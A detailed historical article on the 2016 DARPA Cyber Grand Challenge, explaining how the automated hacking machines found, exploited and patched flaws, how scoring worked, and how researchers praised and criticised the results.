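# How the DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge was received and criticised, 2016–2017

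## What the Cyber Grand Challenge was and how the final went

The Cyber Grand Challenge (CGC) was a hacking contest for computers. DARPA, the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, announced it in October 2013 and held the final on 4 August 2016 in Las Vegas, alongside the hacker conference DEF CON. Seven machines looked for security flaws in software they had not seen before, repaired their own copies and attacked their rivals' copies. The rules barred all human help during play. Mayhem, a machine from the Pittsburgh company ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize.

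### Why DARPA held it

A security flaw is a programming mistake that lets an outsider make a program do something its programmers never intended, such as hand over a password or run the outsider's own code. In 2016 people still found and fixed such mistakes largely by hand. DARPA's *“Mayhem” Declared Preliminary Winner of Historic Cyber Grand Challenge* (2016), the agency's release on the night of the final, called this work "artisanal". DARPA's example was Heartbleed, a flaw that was in many of the world's computers for nearly two and a half years before anyone found it in 2014, by which time it had exposed an estimated half a million secure servers. DARPA cited an estimate that such flaws lasted ten months on average before someone discovered and patched them. An attacker who finds a flaw first has that long to use it, and DARPA's web page for the programme, *CGC*, calls the result an "attacker-dominated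 status quo".

In the contest rules of May 2014, DARPA wrote that virus signatures, intrusion alarms and software updates were slow to arrive because a skilled person first had to work out what was wrong, which could take weeks or months for one problem. The agency wanted a machine that could do this itself, which it called a cyber reasoning system. When DARPA (2013) announced the contest, Mike Walker, the programme manager, said he hoped to shorten the life of a new attack from "zero-day to zero-second". (A zero-day is a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about or has not yet patched.) He modelled the contest on DARPA's races for driverless vehicles, which he credited with starting the self-driving car industry.

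### Capture the flag, and the tools the machines used

Walker took the format from capture the flag (CTF), a contest played by human hackers. Every team's server runs the same unfamiliar, flawed programs and holds secret pieces of data called flags. A team that finds a flaw can fix it on its own server and use it to steal flags from the other teams. Each team also has to keep its programs working, since otherwise the best defence would be to switch them off.

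A typical flaw is the buffer overflow. Lunge Technology's *Overview of released samples* records one that DARPA put into one of the first practice programs. The program sets aside a fixed amount of memory for an input but never checks the input's length. An input that is too long spills into neighbouring memory, where it can overwrite the address of the instruction the program will execute next.

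Fuzzing finds such mistakes by running a program on many altered inputs and watching for crashes. Several competitors built on American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a free fuzzer by Michał Zalewski. AFL records which jumps between blocks of code each input triggers, keeps the inputs that trigger new jumps, and alters those further. It does badly where a program requires one exact value, such as a password, because a random guess at even a four-byte value succeeds only about once in 4.3 billion tries.

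Symbolic execution gets past that kind of check. It treats the input as an unknown, collects the conditions the program places on it along a given path, and uses a constraint solver to compute an input that satisfies them all. In TechSpot's *Mayhem is a machine that can automatically detect, exploit, and patch cybersecurity vulnerabilities*, David Brumley, the Carnegie Mellon professor who led ForAllSecure, compared this to solving the equation x + 5 = 7. The number of paths makes this difficult, because each yes-or-no branch can double it, and thirty branches in a row may give more than a billion.

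Mayhem and Mechanical Phish, the machine from a team with roots at the University of California, Santa Barbara, both combined fuzzing with symbolic execution. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) described the arrangement as a loop. The fuzzer, AFL, explored the program. Symbolic execution then retraced only the inputs that AFL had marked as interesting, looked for branches that no input had yet taken, and computed new inputs that would take them. AFL then continued from those new inputs.

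Patching means changing a program so that an attack on a flaw no longer works. Programmers normally edit the source code, the readable text that a compiler turns into the program. The contest machines received only the compiled program, so they had to rewrite its machine instructions. They could fix the specific flaw, for instance by adding a check on the input's length, or apply generic hardening, which makes whole classes of attack harder without locating any flaw. Mechanical Phish, for example, could encrypt the addresses that tell a program where to resume after a subroutine, so that an attacker who overwrote one could not easily use it to control the program.

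### From 104 teams to seven

DARPA funded seven teams from the start and let others enter at their own expense. In all, 104 teams registered, according to Defense One's *7 advance to finals of DARPA's automated cyber challenge* (2015), and 28 reached the qualifier on 3 June 2015. Their machines had 24 hours to secure 131 programs. DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Qualifying Event* compares this with human contests, which usually set about ten programs over 48 hours. Between them, the teams fixed all 590 flaws that the organisers knew of, but no single machine fixed every one.

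The qualifier was easier than the final in that the machines did not face each other live and an input that merely crashed a program counted as proof of a flaw. Shellphish qualified with a prototype built in a few weeks, which by the team's own account crashed more often than the programs it was meant to crash. Each of the seven finalists received $750,000 to prepare for the next year's event. The computing magazine Communications of the ACM reported that the whole programme had a budget of $55 million.

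### DECREE and the challenge programs

The machines did not compete on Windows or ordinary Linux. DARPA built a special operating system, DECREE (DARPA Experimental Cyber Research Evaluation Environment), on top of Linux for 32-bit x86 processors, and left almost everything out. Programs normally get things done through system calls, which are requests to the operating system to open a file, say, or to send data over a network. DECREE has seven of them. With these a program can:

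- stop running
- send data
- receive data
- wait until a connection is ready
- claim memory
- release memory
- obtain random numbers

A DECREE program cannot create or open a file. *Your tool works better than mine?* (2016), a post by Trail of Bits, a security firm that had competed in the qualifier, adds that DECREE has no threads (several strands of a program running at once), no signals (interruptions from the operating system) and no shared memory. A single challenge could still consist of several programs that passed messages to each other over fixed channels, so it was officially called a "challenge set".

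DECREE programs also run the same way every time if they start from the same conditions and receive the same input. *What is DECREE?* (2016), by Legitimate Business Syndicate, the organisers of DEF CON's own capture-the-flag game, explains that such a program executes the same instructions and accesses the same memory on each run. An analysis tool can therefore replay a crash exactly, which is harder to do on a normal computer.

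DARPA advertised DECREE as incompatible with any other software in the world and presented this as a safety measure, because an attack that a machine devised for a DECREE program would not run against real servers. Many members of Team Shellphish thought DECREE did more than anything else to make the contest possible with the technology of the day, because its simplicity let them work on analysing programs without dealing with the complexity of a full operating system.

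The challenge programs were small, original network services with one or more deliberate flaws. Trail of Bits listed games, content management systems and image processors among them. Yan, in *Challenge Information*, describes a text adventure in which the player must help a man named Bob escape a world with seven portals, one for each system call. Another program, by Williams, simulates a simple 16-bit computer with its own processor and memory manager. Some were modelled on past software flaws, including a practice program that recreated MS08-067, a flaw in Windows.

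According to *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018), an account of the scoring by people who worked on it, each program's author also had to supply a working attack on every flaw they had planted and a generator that could produce thousands of legitimate test conversations. Each conversation came with a rule for checking the program's answers. The final used 82 challenge sets.

### One round of the final

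When a new program entered the game, the referee, a system that DARPA operated, gave an identical copy to all seven machines, and every copy started answering requests immediately. The machines began to analyse the new program while also working on the others in play. Most rounds had 15 programs in total.

A quick machine may soon find an input that crashes the program. It then tries to turn the crash into a proof of vulnerability, a small program that interacts with a rival's copy and shows the referee that an attacker could exploit the flaw. The proof can crash the target while forcing two of the processor's registers to values agreed with the referee beforehand. One of the two must be the instruction pointer, which holds the address of the next instruction, so anyone with that much control could probably make the target run their own code. Alternatively, the proof can read four consecutive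 bytes from a page of secret random data in the target's memory, which stands in for stealing a password or a key. The referee launches the proof in the round after the machine submits it.

Defence takes longer because the earliest patch for our program goes live in round 23, according to DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2016). Throughout round 22, the patching machine's copy is out of service and scores nothing, while the six rivals may download the patched version and search it for mistakes. For a program already established in the game, the wait for a patch is one round shorter. Machines could also submit rules for filtering network traffic, but only two teams used them.

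Meanwhile, the referee sends each copy a stream of ordinary requests to check that it still works and has not slowed down. It mixes the proofs of vulnerability in with these requests and hides where each one comes from, so a machine cannot protect itself by blocking its opponents' addresses. At the end of the round, the referee multiplies the marks for availability, defence and attack, according to DARPA's brochure for the event, *World's First All-Machine Hacking Tournament*.

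The seven machines stood on a stage with no network connection to the outside. A robot carried the data out on Blu-ray discs. The machines' builders watched from a lounge beside the stage.

### How long it took, and who won

DARPA's *Cyber Grand Challenge CFE Event Plan* (2016) scheduled 96 rounds of about 270 seconds, each followed by a break of at least 30 seconds, for a total of about eight hours. The referees could lengthen the breaks, and play lasted nine hours and twelve minutes, from nine in the morning until 6:13 in the evening, going by the start and end times in Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, the official archive of the final.

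Published accounts disagree on how long the final lasted. A Linux.com report, *DARPA Cyber Grand Challenge Ends With Mayhem*, gives eight hours, while Campus Technology's *Carnegie Mellon Win Attests to Benefits of Automated Security in DARPA Competition* (2016) gives twelve. DARPA has published "almost 10", "more than eight" and "nearly twelve". The stage show may have added to the confusion, because it ran from five to eight in the evening and the commentators were mostly narrating rounds that the machines had finished hours earlier. Some accounts also count 95 rounds instead of 96, apparently because DARPA numbered them from 0 to 95.

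The final totals come from the official score files, which a security researcher writing as fuzyll (2016), in *The Only Winning Move*, extracted and added up:

| Place | Machine | Team | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mayhem | ForAllSecure, Pittsburgh | 270,042 |
| 2 | Xandra | TECHx (GrammaTech and the University of Virginia) | 262,036 |
| 3 | Mechanical Phish | Shellphish, Santa Barbara | 254,452 |
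| 4 | Rubeus | Deep Red (Raytheon) | 251,759 |
| 5 | Galactica | CodeJitsu (Berkeley, Syracuse and the startup Cyberhaven) | 247,534 |
| 6 | Jima | CSDS (a team of two at the University of Idaho) | 246,437 |
| 7 | Crspy | disekt, Athens, Georgia | 236,248 |

The scores were close. Crspy came last with 87 per cent of the winner's points, and third place, which won $750,000, finished about one per cent ahead of fourth, which received a trophy. DARPA (2016) confirmed Mayhem's win the next morning but did not verify third place until 7 August. By then Mayhem had also played in DEF CON's contest for human teams.

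Mayhem won even though data reached it too slowly for it to do anything in roughly the last thirty rounds. Xandra, which came second, ranked first in defence, second in availability and fourth in attack, according to its builders' paper, *Xandra*. Team Shellphish reported that Mechanical Phish had landed more successful attacks than any other machine, and blamed its third place on game strategy. Together, the seven machines produced successful proofs of vulnerability for 20 of the 82 challenge sets.

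In 2016 and 2017, some observers saw the final as a milestone, the first public demonstration that machines could find and patch flaws on their own. Others doubted that much could be learned about real software from results on small programs in a stripped-down operating system. The third main reaction was concern about misuse, because a machine that can prove a flaw to a referee has already built most of an attack.

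## The praise: machines can find and patch flaws on their own

Before the final, companies, researchers and criminals already used automatic tools to search for flaws, but people still had to write and install the patches, as Simonite reported in *Pentagon Bot Battle Shows How Computers Can Fix Their Own Flaws* for MIT Technology Review. The favourable view of the contest rests on seven machines having done the whole job in public, including the patching. Walker said in the release from DARPA (2016) that this was "clear proof of principle" for cyber defence at machine speed.

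Arati Prabhakar, DARPA's director, hoped the technology would end what she called the "reactive patch cycle". The US Department of Defense's *DARPA*, a news report from the award ceremony, quotes her hope for "some foundation of cybersecurity" across the whole information system, though she did not promise invulnerability. At the same ceremony, Walker compared the machines to Stanley, the driverless car that won DARPA's race in 2005. He admitted that they had limits comparable to Stanley's, which could not handle streets or traffic. By 2016, however, cars descended from Stanley and its rivals were driving on American roads. Walker asked the audience to imagine a text message from the system guarding their business, reporting a new flaw in their document reader and a patch the system had already written.

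People outside DARPA also saw uses for the technology. Peter Lee, who led research at Microsoft and attended the final, told Simonite that automatic fixes would be "a very big deal" for something like Windows or Office. Tim Bryant of Raytheon, which built Rubeus, expected to talk to operators of critical infrastructure such as power networks.

Brumley called Mayhem's win a first step. His larger argument was about scale, and he supported it with results on real software. *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (Brumley, 2018) describes a study in which his Carnegie Mellon group ran Mayhem on 37,391 programs from Debian, a version of Linux. Mayhem found 13,875 new bugs and produced 250 exploits that would give an attacker a command line, at 28 cents per bug and $21 per exploit. The study covered only finding and exploiting flaws, so the contest itself was the main evidence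 for automatic patching.

The press was enthusiastic. ForAllSecure's *Mayhem Wins DARPA CGC* lists about fifty items from that week, including reprints and press releases. Defense One's *Artificial Intelligence Just Changed the Future of Information Security* (2016) concluded that machines could now quickly find many types of flaw in vast amounts of code. Cade Metz's report for Wired was headlined "Hackers Don't Have to Be Human Anymore. This Bot Battle Proves It", and Brookings' *Cyber Grand Challenge contrasts today's cybersecurity risks* took it as a starting point. Many stories gave totals of roughly 650 flaws or attacks and 420 patches, but Walker was most impressed by a single flaw.

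### Crackaddr

In 2002 Mark Dowd was reading the source code of Sendmail, an email server that dates from 1983, when he found a buffer overflow in crackaddr, the function that parses email addresses. The flaw became public early the next year. Crackaddr copies an address into a fixed-size buffer and keeps a marker for how far it may write. It should move the marker back at an opening bracket, to reserve room for the closing one, and forward again at the closing bracket. In one case the programmers left out the backward move, so each such pair of brackets moves the marker forward, and after enough pairs it lies beyond the end of the buffer.

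This was hard for program analysis tools because the error only matters after many repetitions. A tool has to follow the loop through a long sequence of characters, each of which can change what the loop does next, so the number of possible states soon becomes unmanageable. Simply limiting the input's length does not work as a patch, because some long inputs are legitimate. In 2011 Thomas Dullien, a researcher also known as Halvar Flake, presented crackaddr as a flaw that static analysis (examining code without running it) could not detect, and wrote a shortened version to demonstrate this. According to the contest archive's *Challenge Information* entry, some tools had since handled the shortened version but not the original. The contest's version closely followed the original and added some complexity.

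The program was in play from round 33 to round 47. Mayhem, Rubeus and Jima attacked it in every round from 34 onwards and failed each time. Mechanical Phish's first proofs of vulnerability succeeded in round 46, against four rivals, and five more succeeded in round 47. Communications of the ACM reported that one of the event's commentators, known as Visi, called the flaw "the Everest of program analysis". Walker told Defense One that he still could not find a machine that solved even a heavily abbreviated version, a stronger claim than the archive supports.

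It is less clear whether program analysis met Dullien's challenge. He had aimed it at tools that reason about code, and had not said that fuzzers would struggle. A security researcher writing as mechanicalnull points to a note in the post-contest analysis suggesting that Mechanical Phish's fuzzer probably produced the attack. mechanicalnull later tried AFL++, a successor to AFL, on a single laptop core. It crashed the shortened version in under three minutes and the original function within minutes. For the contest version, mechanicalnull first had to give the fuzzer a list of command words extracted from the program. Even then, one run of about six hours missed the flaw, while a second found it within about an hour.

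Small changes could also defeat the fuzzer. When mechanicalnull doubled either the buffer or the safety margin in the shortened version, AFL++ found no crash in 24 hours. Mechanical Phish, however, went beyond finding a crash and produced a working proof, from the compiled program alone and with no human help during play. This was a real success for automatic exploitation, but only weak evidence that machines could reason about loops like this one.

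### The other historical flaws

Crackaddr was one of six "rematch" challenges, programs that the organisers modelled on famous flaws. According to Zurier (2016), in *Team With Carnegie Mellon Roots Wins Machine Hacking Contest*, they were meant to test whether such a machine, had it existed at the time, could have found and patched the original flaw. One challenge recreated the flaw behind SQL Slammer, a worm (a self-spreading program) that disabled 75,000 systems in under ten minutes in 2003. Another recreated Heartbleed. A third, described in Cromulence's *CROMU 00093*, imitated three network services that helped the Morris worm spread in 1988.

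Simonite reported that the teams together fixed five of the six flaws. Zurier adds that six of the seven machines patched SQL Slammer and six proved the flaw. Six also patched Heartbleed, but only one proved it. All this took minutes, whereas Visi said people had needed days and weeks.

The machines also found flaws that the organisers had not planted. Jima discovered and fixed one, and Chris (2017), in a message to the security mailing list DailyDave, counted unintended flaws in at least five of the 20 programs that the machines exploited.

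The Heartbleed result looks odd because at least five machines patched a flaw they never proved. Some may have found it but failed to build a proof. A machine can also protect a program without finding a flaw.

### Repairing a flaw and hardening a program

Mayhem used both general protections and fixes for particular bugs. Brumley compares the general protections to seatbelts. One of them, the stack canary, puts a known value in memory next to the address an attacker wants to overwrite, and stops the program if that value changes. When Mayhem found a particular bug, it could also rewrite the faulty code to add a safety check.

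Mechanical Phish relied on hardening. Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018), in *Mechanical Phish*, write that their patching system did not directly use the machine's information about how to exploit a program. In many cases the hardening made the flaw impossible to exploit. Where it did not, rivals still had to study the patched program and adapt their attacks. To make that study difficult, the team added an instruction that could freeze QEMU, a widely used emulator. The organisers' display system froze when it tried to show an attack on one of these programs. The team also put a back door in the patched programs in case a rival copied them. Such tricks make sense in a contest, but they are not the kind of fix that Lee had in mind for Windows.

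Hardening can protect ordinary users before anyone knows about a flaw, but it slows programs down, and the contest penalised slow programs. Brumley's team thought that if a patch added more than 5 per cent overhead, it might be better to leave the flawed original in place unless someone seemed to be attacking it. Simonite reported that Raytheon's Rubeus produced a working fix so complex that it took computing power away from other programs on the same machine. Shellphish partly offset such overhead by speeding up the original programs, many of which the organisers had compiled without the usual optimisations.

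Patching too readily was expensive as well. A few hours before the start, Shellphish decided that Mechanical Phish should install every patch as soon as it was ready, even though each one cost a round of defence points. The team later recalculated its score under other strategies:

| Strategy | Points | Place |
|---|---|---|
| Install every patch when ready (what happened) | 254,452 | 3rd |
| Patch only after finding an exploit | 271,506 | 1st |
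| Attack but never patch | 267,065 | 2nd |
| Neither attack nor patch | 255,678 | 3rd |

By this estimate, Mechanical Phish would have scored slightly more if it had done nothing. This suggests that deciding when to install a patch was as important as being able to write one. It does not mean that patches are useless, because the result depends on DARPA's scoring rules and on how few programs the competitors exploited.

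### An exchange between two machines

The most vivid evidence for the favourable view came out a year later. Jordan Wiens had worked on a two-hour video analysis of the final. Wiens (2017), in *DARPA CGC Recap*, described what looked like a duel between two of the machines over several rounds:

1. One machine exploited a buffer overflow in a rival's program and stole secret data, in a way that hid the memory address it was reading from.
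2. The rival responded in the shortest time possible with a generic patch, which prevented the program from running code that an attacker had placed in that area of memory.
3. The attacker switched to an attack built from pieces of the program's own code. This got around the patch, but the address was now visible in the network traffic.
4. The defender installed a network filter that blocked the first few bytes of the address, and the attack stopped working.

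All of this took less time than very good human hackers would need to exploit the flaw once, at least with unfamiliar tools and under stress. Wiens based that comparison on data from a separate challenge for people. But he cautioned that he could not see inside the machines, and even some of the teams did not know why their systems had acted as they did. The patch was part of a standard set that the defending team applied to some programs, so the machine may not have been responding to the attack. The defender also never repaired the overflow, since the second attack still exploited it.

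### The jobs debate

The Register's *Game over, security researchers* said DARPA's bug hunters were "coming for your jobs". Andrew Ruef of Trail of Bits had made a similar prediction the year before, saying that the contest was there "to put hackers out of work" (quoted in Dickson, *The robot cyberwars are coming*).

Researchers at security companies were calmer. Mikael Albrect of F-Secure said in ITPro's *Should we be worried about robot bug hunters?* that his company received about 500,000 suspicious files and as many suspicious web addresses a day, and had realised some 15 years earlier that people could not check them all. He did not think automated systems understood threats well enough to adapt to fundamental changes. Luis Corrons of Panda said that without automation his industry would have needed hundreds of thousands of engineers, which no company could have afforded. He thought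 automated tools had mostly taken on work that nobody would have paid people to do.

Both men were speaking largely from experience with malware, where the task is to sort harmful files from harmless ones, which is different from finding unknown flaws. Corrons expected full automation to find more flaws and leave the complex ones to people. Brumley similarly told Defense One that computers could easily work through huge numbers of programs, while people still seemed better at analysing a large one in depth. Walker also expected a partnership between people and machines. The match that began the next day was a chance to compare people and machines directly.

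### Mayhem against human teams

The organisers of DEF CON's capture the flag had adopted DARPA's format so that the winning machine could take part. One of them, a hacker known as Gynophage, told Simonite that the machine "could absolutely be in the top five", although he expected humans to win in the end because of their adaptability. Walker, less hopeful, told DARPA that anything better than last place would be shocking, and that he would mainly be watching the first few minutes, when speed might give the machine an advantage.

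Mayhem finished last of 15, as Communications of the ACM reported. The official scores from the organisers, LegitBS (2016), gave it 72,047 points, against 73,368 for the team just above it and 113,555 for the winners, Carnegie Mellon's Plaid Parliament of Pwning (PPP). Dickson was therefore wrong to write in the Daily Dot that it had not come last. The organisers also said that Mayhem had been ahead of human teams many times during the game, and Brumley wrote that it was beating some of them on two of the three days.

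Mayhem's builders thought the comparison was not entirely fair. In *The Hacker Mind Podcast* (Vamosi), which ForAllSecure produces, they explain that DARPA had kept its contest software secret for security reasons, so the DEF CON organisers had to write their own version and had little chance to test it with Mayhem. The network traffic each team received had the sender and receiver swapped. Human players noticed and corrected this, but Mayhem could not interpret the data until Alex Rebert, its team captain, spent much of a night fixing the problem, which the rules of this contest allowed. Mayhem then found a few more crashes.

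The format also put Mayhem at a disadvantage. DARPA's final had used dozens of programs, many of them fairly easy, whereas DEF CON used about a dozen very hard ones, so Mayhem gained less from working on many programs at once. These explanations come from people with an interest in Mayhem's reputation, but the swapped data is a specific fault, and it illustrates the lack of flexibility that Gynophage had expected to decide the match.

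Mayhem still impressed its opponents. George Hotz, famous for unlocking the iPhone as a teenager, was playing for PPP and found a bug that looked very awkward to exploit. While he was working on an exploit, Mayhem attacked his team through the same bug. PPP and other teams also copied some of Mayhem's patches, partly because PPP's players knew that the patches would not contain a hidden back door.

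Shellphish, the only team to qualify for both contests, let Mechanical Phish work alongside its human players and came tenth. The machine started its own search from the players' interactions with each program, and Shoshitaishvili and colleagues report that it found more than half of the flaws the team discovered this way. Rebert objects that in such mixed teams it is hard to tell whether the people or the machine deserve the credit.

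AI systems have since become much more capable, though their results against people in 2026 were mixed. In 2025, seven systems based on large language models competed in the final of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge to find and patch flaws in more than 54 million lines of code, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws*. In July 2026, an "AI hacker" came 18th in the general division at Codegate, a hacking contest in Seoul (유, 2026, *해킹대회 첫 출전한 'AI해커' 성적표 18위···사람 넘기엔 아직*). In August, *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reported that teams using AI were faster in benchmarks by the training company Hack The Box, but that the best human team solved more challenges. By December, OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the UK AI Security Institute's hardest cyber range, a simulated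 network for testing attacks, according to Kovacs (2026) in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round*.

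## The doubts: did results on simplified programs say anything about real software?

Walker raised the most obvious doubt himself. According to the US Department of Defense, he told the audience at the award ceremony that the machines worked only on a very simple research operating system and used a huge amount of computing power to analyse small example services. The flaws they found were less complex than real ones, and a great deal of engineering remained before such machines could guard a working network. He compared them with Stanley to make this point. The organisers and the sceptics therefore agreed that the environment was artificial, but not on how much this mattered.

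### Small programs on a simple system

Team Shellphish had credited DECREE's simplicity with making the contest possible. The size of the programs mattered too, particularly for patching. Price and colleagues wanted the machines to correct individual mistakes instead of applying generic hardening, so the scoring penalised a patched program that used noticeably more memory or processor time than the original. But some challenge programs were so small that a single extra page of memory could reduce the availability mark to zero. To soften this, the organisers padded the programs with a PDF file and a calculation over its contents, neither of which the programs needed. Teams found they could strip out the padding and use the freed memory and processor time for hardening. Many patched programs used fewer resources than the originals. Commercial software has no such padding, so a machine that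 hardened it could not offset the added memory and processor time in this way.

Shortly before the final, Trail of Bits had offered a way to run the challenge programs without DECREE. Two of its interns had ported the programs, of which DARPA had by then published over 100, to Windows, Mac OS X and Linux, replacing DECREE's system calls with native equivalents and changing as little else as they could. The company argued that the programs approximated real software well enough to serve as a standard test for analysis tools. Earlier test collections used short snippets of flawed code, whereas these were whole programs in which flaws were fairly rare. Unlike real applications, they also came with a list of their flaws, so a researcher could tell what a tool had missed.

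Trail of Bits was very confident that the list was complete. But in the final, which used new programs, the machines exploited flaws that the organisers had not planted, which gave some reason for caution. Porting also left the programs as small as before, so it dealt with the complaint about DECREE but not the one about size.

Results on widely used software are more persuasive. ForAllSecure's *Applying Cyber Grand Challenge Technology To Real Software* describes how one of the company's engineers ran Mayhem on objdump, a standard tool that displays the contents of compiled programs. Others had already fuzzed objdump's main library heavily, and new bug reports had become rare, so new finds would suggest that Mayhem could reach flaws that other tools missed. Mayhem found more than ten flaws in about 60 hours on one workstation. The published list, with catalogue numbers from 2017, has twelve: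 three that corrupt memory and might let an attacker run code, eight that can reveal data from memory, and one that only crashes the program.

The vendor ran this test itself, and its post ends with an invitation to try the product. It did not run an ordinary fuzzer for the same 60 hours as a comparison. Objdump is also a convenient target, since it just reads a file and prints a result. Still, these were real flaws in software that programmers use every day. The test did not cover patching. The library's human maintainer wrote the patches, some of which removed a whole pattern of mistakes at once.

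### What the headline totals counted

The Register reported that the machines had found and patched 420 flaws and created 650 proofs of concept. Other stories gave 650 as the number of flaws. The machines proved flaws in only 20 challenge sets, so neither number can be a count of the different flaws they proved.

Communications of the ACM gives the smaller figure as 421 and describes it as new pieces of security software, which suggests that the figure counts replacement programs. Seven machines could have produced 574 of these by each patching all 82 challenge sets once. The 650 were probably proofs, many of them for the same flaw, since each machine wrote its own and could send a different one to each of its six rivals. It is unclear how anyone arrived at the exact figure.

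We also can't tell from the total of 421 how many patches worked. In the qualifier, the organisers ran their own attacks against every patched program. They dropped this in the final, where they expected the machines to keep changing their programs in response to each other. A patch therefore only had to withstand the attacks that rivals built, and no rival built a successful one for 62 of the 82 challenge sets. Price and colleagues later wrote that using the organisers' attacks in the final might have demonstrated the machines' patching better.

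Chris Eagle, a co-author of that paper, gave a more modest summary on the DailyDave mailing list in April 2017. He mentioned the 20 challenge sets and the unintended flaws, and also reported that most of the flaws the machines found were stack overflows. In his opinion, only one legitimate, successful proof worked by corrupting the heap.

The stack is the area of memory where a program keeps the addresses it will return to, often at a predictable distance from a buffer. The heap is memory that a program claims piece by piece as it runs, so what lies next to a buffer depends on what the program has already claimed and released, which usually makes an attack harder to build. Heap flaws are common in real software. Nine of the twelve flaws in the objdump list were heap flaws, although ForAllSecure reported finding them but not exploiting them.

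Eagle also said that in one respect the contest was harder for the machines than attacking real software. Every challenge program that used a heap managed it with custom code that the competitors had never seen, whereas an attacker on Windows or Linux can study the standard heap code in advance.

A stack overflow can also be hard to exploit. Fraze wrote a challenge program that simulates a gambling parlour and stores dice rolls in a fixed-size array. If the player asks for more than 16 rounds of dice, the extra rolls overwrite other parts of the stack. Crashing the program is easy, but the values that end up in the processor's registers come from a random number generator, so it is hard to set them to the values the referee requires.

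Tyler Nighswander, who worked on Mayhem, made a similar defence. In *CGC Wrapup Video*, a later DailyDave thread, he wrote that the challenges were not "buffer overflow 101" (Nighswander, 2017). By his count, Mayhem exploited 11 programs before it began to fail, and Mechanical Phish exploited 15 over the whole game. He jokingly blamed the low total on Mayhem's breakdown, calling this explanation "totally neutral". Even so, all 82 challenge sets were exploitable, since the programs' authors had supplied a working attack for every planted flaw, and the most successful attacker exploited fewer than one in five.

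### How an idle machine could have come third

A machine's score for each challenge set in each round was availability × security × evaluation × 100. DARPA's *Scoring a Challenge Binary Set* lists the first three terms. After noticing that the live broadcast had shown two contradictory versions of the formula, fuzyll found the full one in the event's brochure.

Availability was scored from 0 to 1. Security was 2, or 1 if any rival's attack succeeded. Evaluation, the mark for attack, started at 1 and rose by one sixth for each rival the machine successfully attacked. The maximum was 400 points, as Lunge Technology's *Scores as of this round* confirms.

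| Situation | Availability | Security | Evaluation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle, and no rival's attack succeeds | 1 | 2 | 1 | 200 |
| Idle, and a rival's attack succeeds | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100 |
| Out of service while a patch goes in | 0 | any | any | 0 |
| Secure, and successfully attacks three rivals | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 300 |
| Secure, and successfully attacks all six rivals | 1 | 2 | 2 | 400 |

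In a round with 15 programs, two of which rivals can exploit, an idle machine earns 13 × 200 + 2 × 100 = 2,800 points out of a possible 6,000. If it patches a program that nobody can exploit, it loses 200 points while the patch is installed and never gets them back. If it patches one that a rival exploits in every round, it loses only 100 points and then earns an extra 100 per round, so it breaks even after one round. Patching therefore raised a machine's score only when a rival had a working attack, which was rarely the case.

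Adding up all 96 rounds, fuzyll calculated that an idle machine would have scored 258,500 points and come third. Team Shellphish's estimate was slightly lower but also put the idle machine third. Both figures are estimates, and fuzyll pointed out that some attacks may have failed only because every rival had already patched the flaw. Such attacks would have worked on an idle machine and lowered its score.

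In the qualifier, an idle machine would have scored nothing, because the organisers' own attacks counted. But fuzyll thought the final was well designed. The organisers wanted machines that could analyse a flaw well enough to both prove and repair it, and in fuzyll's view the idle machine's good result in the final reflected how difficult that was.

The same arithmetic explains how Mayhem could break down and still win. Defense One reported that it was inoperable for about half of the rounds, while Computerworld put the failure in the last 30. The round-by-round scores that fuzyll extracted help to reconcile the two accounts. In the first 30 rounds, Mayhem built a lead of about 11,700 points over a hypothetical idle machine. Over the other 66, it scored about 160 points fewer than the idle machine would have. It still launched attacks for some of that time, including the failed ones on crackaddr,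 but they earned very few points. From round 71 to round 94, it scored exactly what an idle machine would have. The Register wrote that Mayhem had repaired itself before the end, but the scores show no sign of a recovery.

### The argument on DailyDave

Dave Aitel, who founded the security company Immunity and ran DailyDave, thought that anything to do with playing the game was a distraction. It was telling, wrote Aitel (2017), in *CGC Wrapup Video*, that Mayhem had won "despite being basically off for half the contest". So much of the score depended on performance, in his view, that researchers could not get from it what they needed to know. In April 2017, Aitel had put this as three questions:

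1. Did the machines really differ in the flaws they could find, or was the final score "essentially noise"?
2. Did adding a constraint solver to a fuzzer make it 10 per cent better, or 1 per cent?
3. Which flaws could no machine find, and why?

Part of the difficulty was access to data. Dan Guido of Trail of Bits had opened the April discussion by saying that DARPA had not released the raw data from the final. David Manouchehri replied that some of it had been online for months. Ryan Stortz then said that the operating system kernel used in the final and the code that measured the scores were still missing, and that this prevented a lot of analysis. Eagle agreed that nobody could repeat the performance measurements without the scoring code, but wrote that researchers could replay most of the successful attacks on public virtual machines.

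Some attacks were harder to replay because they depended on the values the contest hardware returned for cpuid, an instruction that identifies the processor. One team had used cpuid to set a trap. In most of its patched programs, it added an easy buffer overflow that rivals could reach in their analysis tools but not on the contest's computers. Several rivals tried to exploit it.

On 24 April, Nighswander told the list about Lunge Technology's new archive, which made the results easier to browse. He called it a great start but doubted that it would answer everyone's questions.

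Aitel's first doubt remained unsettled. The machines could see the attacks that rivals sent them, so, as Aitel noted in August, a machine might have either found a successful attack itself or copied it. Wiens posted a screenshot of every team's successful attacks. In one case Mechanical Phish had exploited a flaw first and Mayhem later, and Aitel could not tell whether Mayhem was replaying the earlier attack.

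Aitel (2018) gave a partial answer to the second question in *To DARPA, re CGC!*, quoting an experiment that Yan Shoshitaishvili of Shellphish ran on 232 contest programs. AFL alone, running on six processor cores, produced 106 crashes. When two of the six cores ran Driller, Shellphish's symbolic execution tool, the total rose to 111, an improvement of about 5 per cent. With four cores for AFL and twelve for Driller, the total was 118, but Shoshitaishvili ran out of money before he could test AFL alone on 16 cores for comparison.

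AFL also had a dictionary, a list of likely input words, which helps it get past some of the exact-value checks that symbolic execution is meant to solve. Aitel remained unconvinced that solvers were worth the effort. He also thought the number of crashes was the wrong measure, and wanted to know which flaws each tool found that the others missed.

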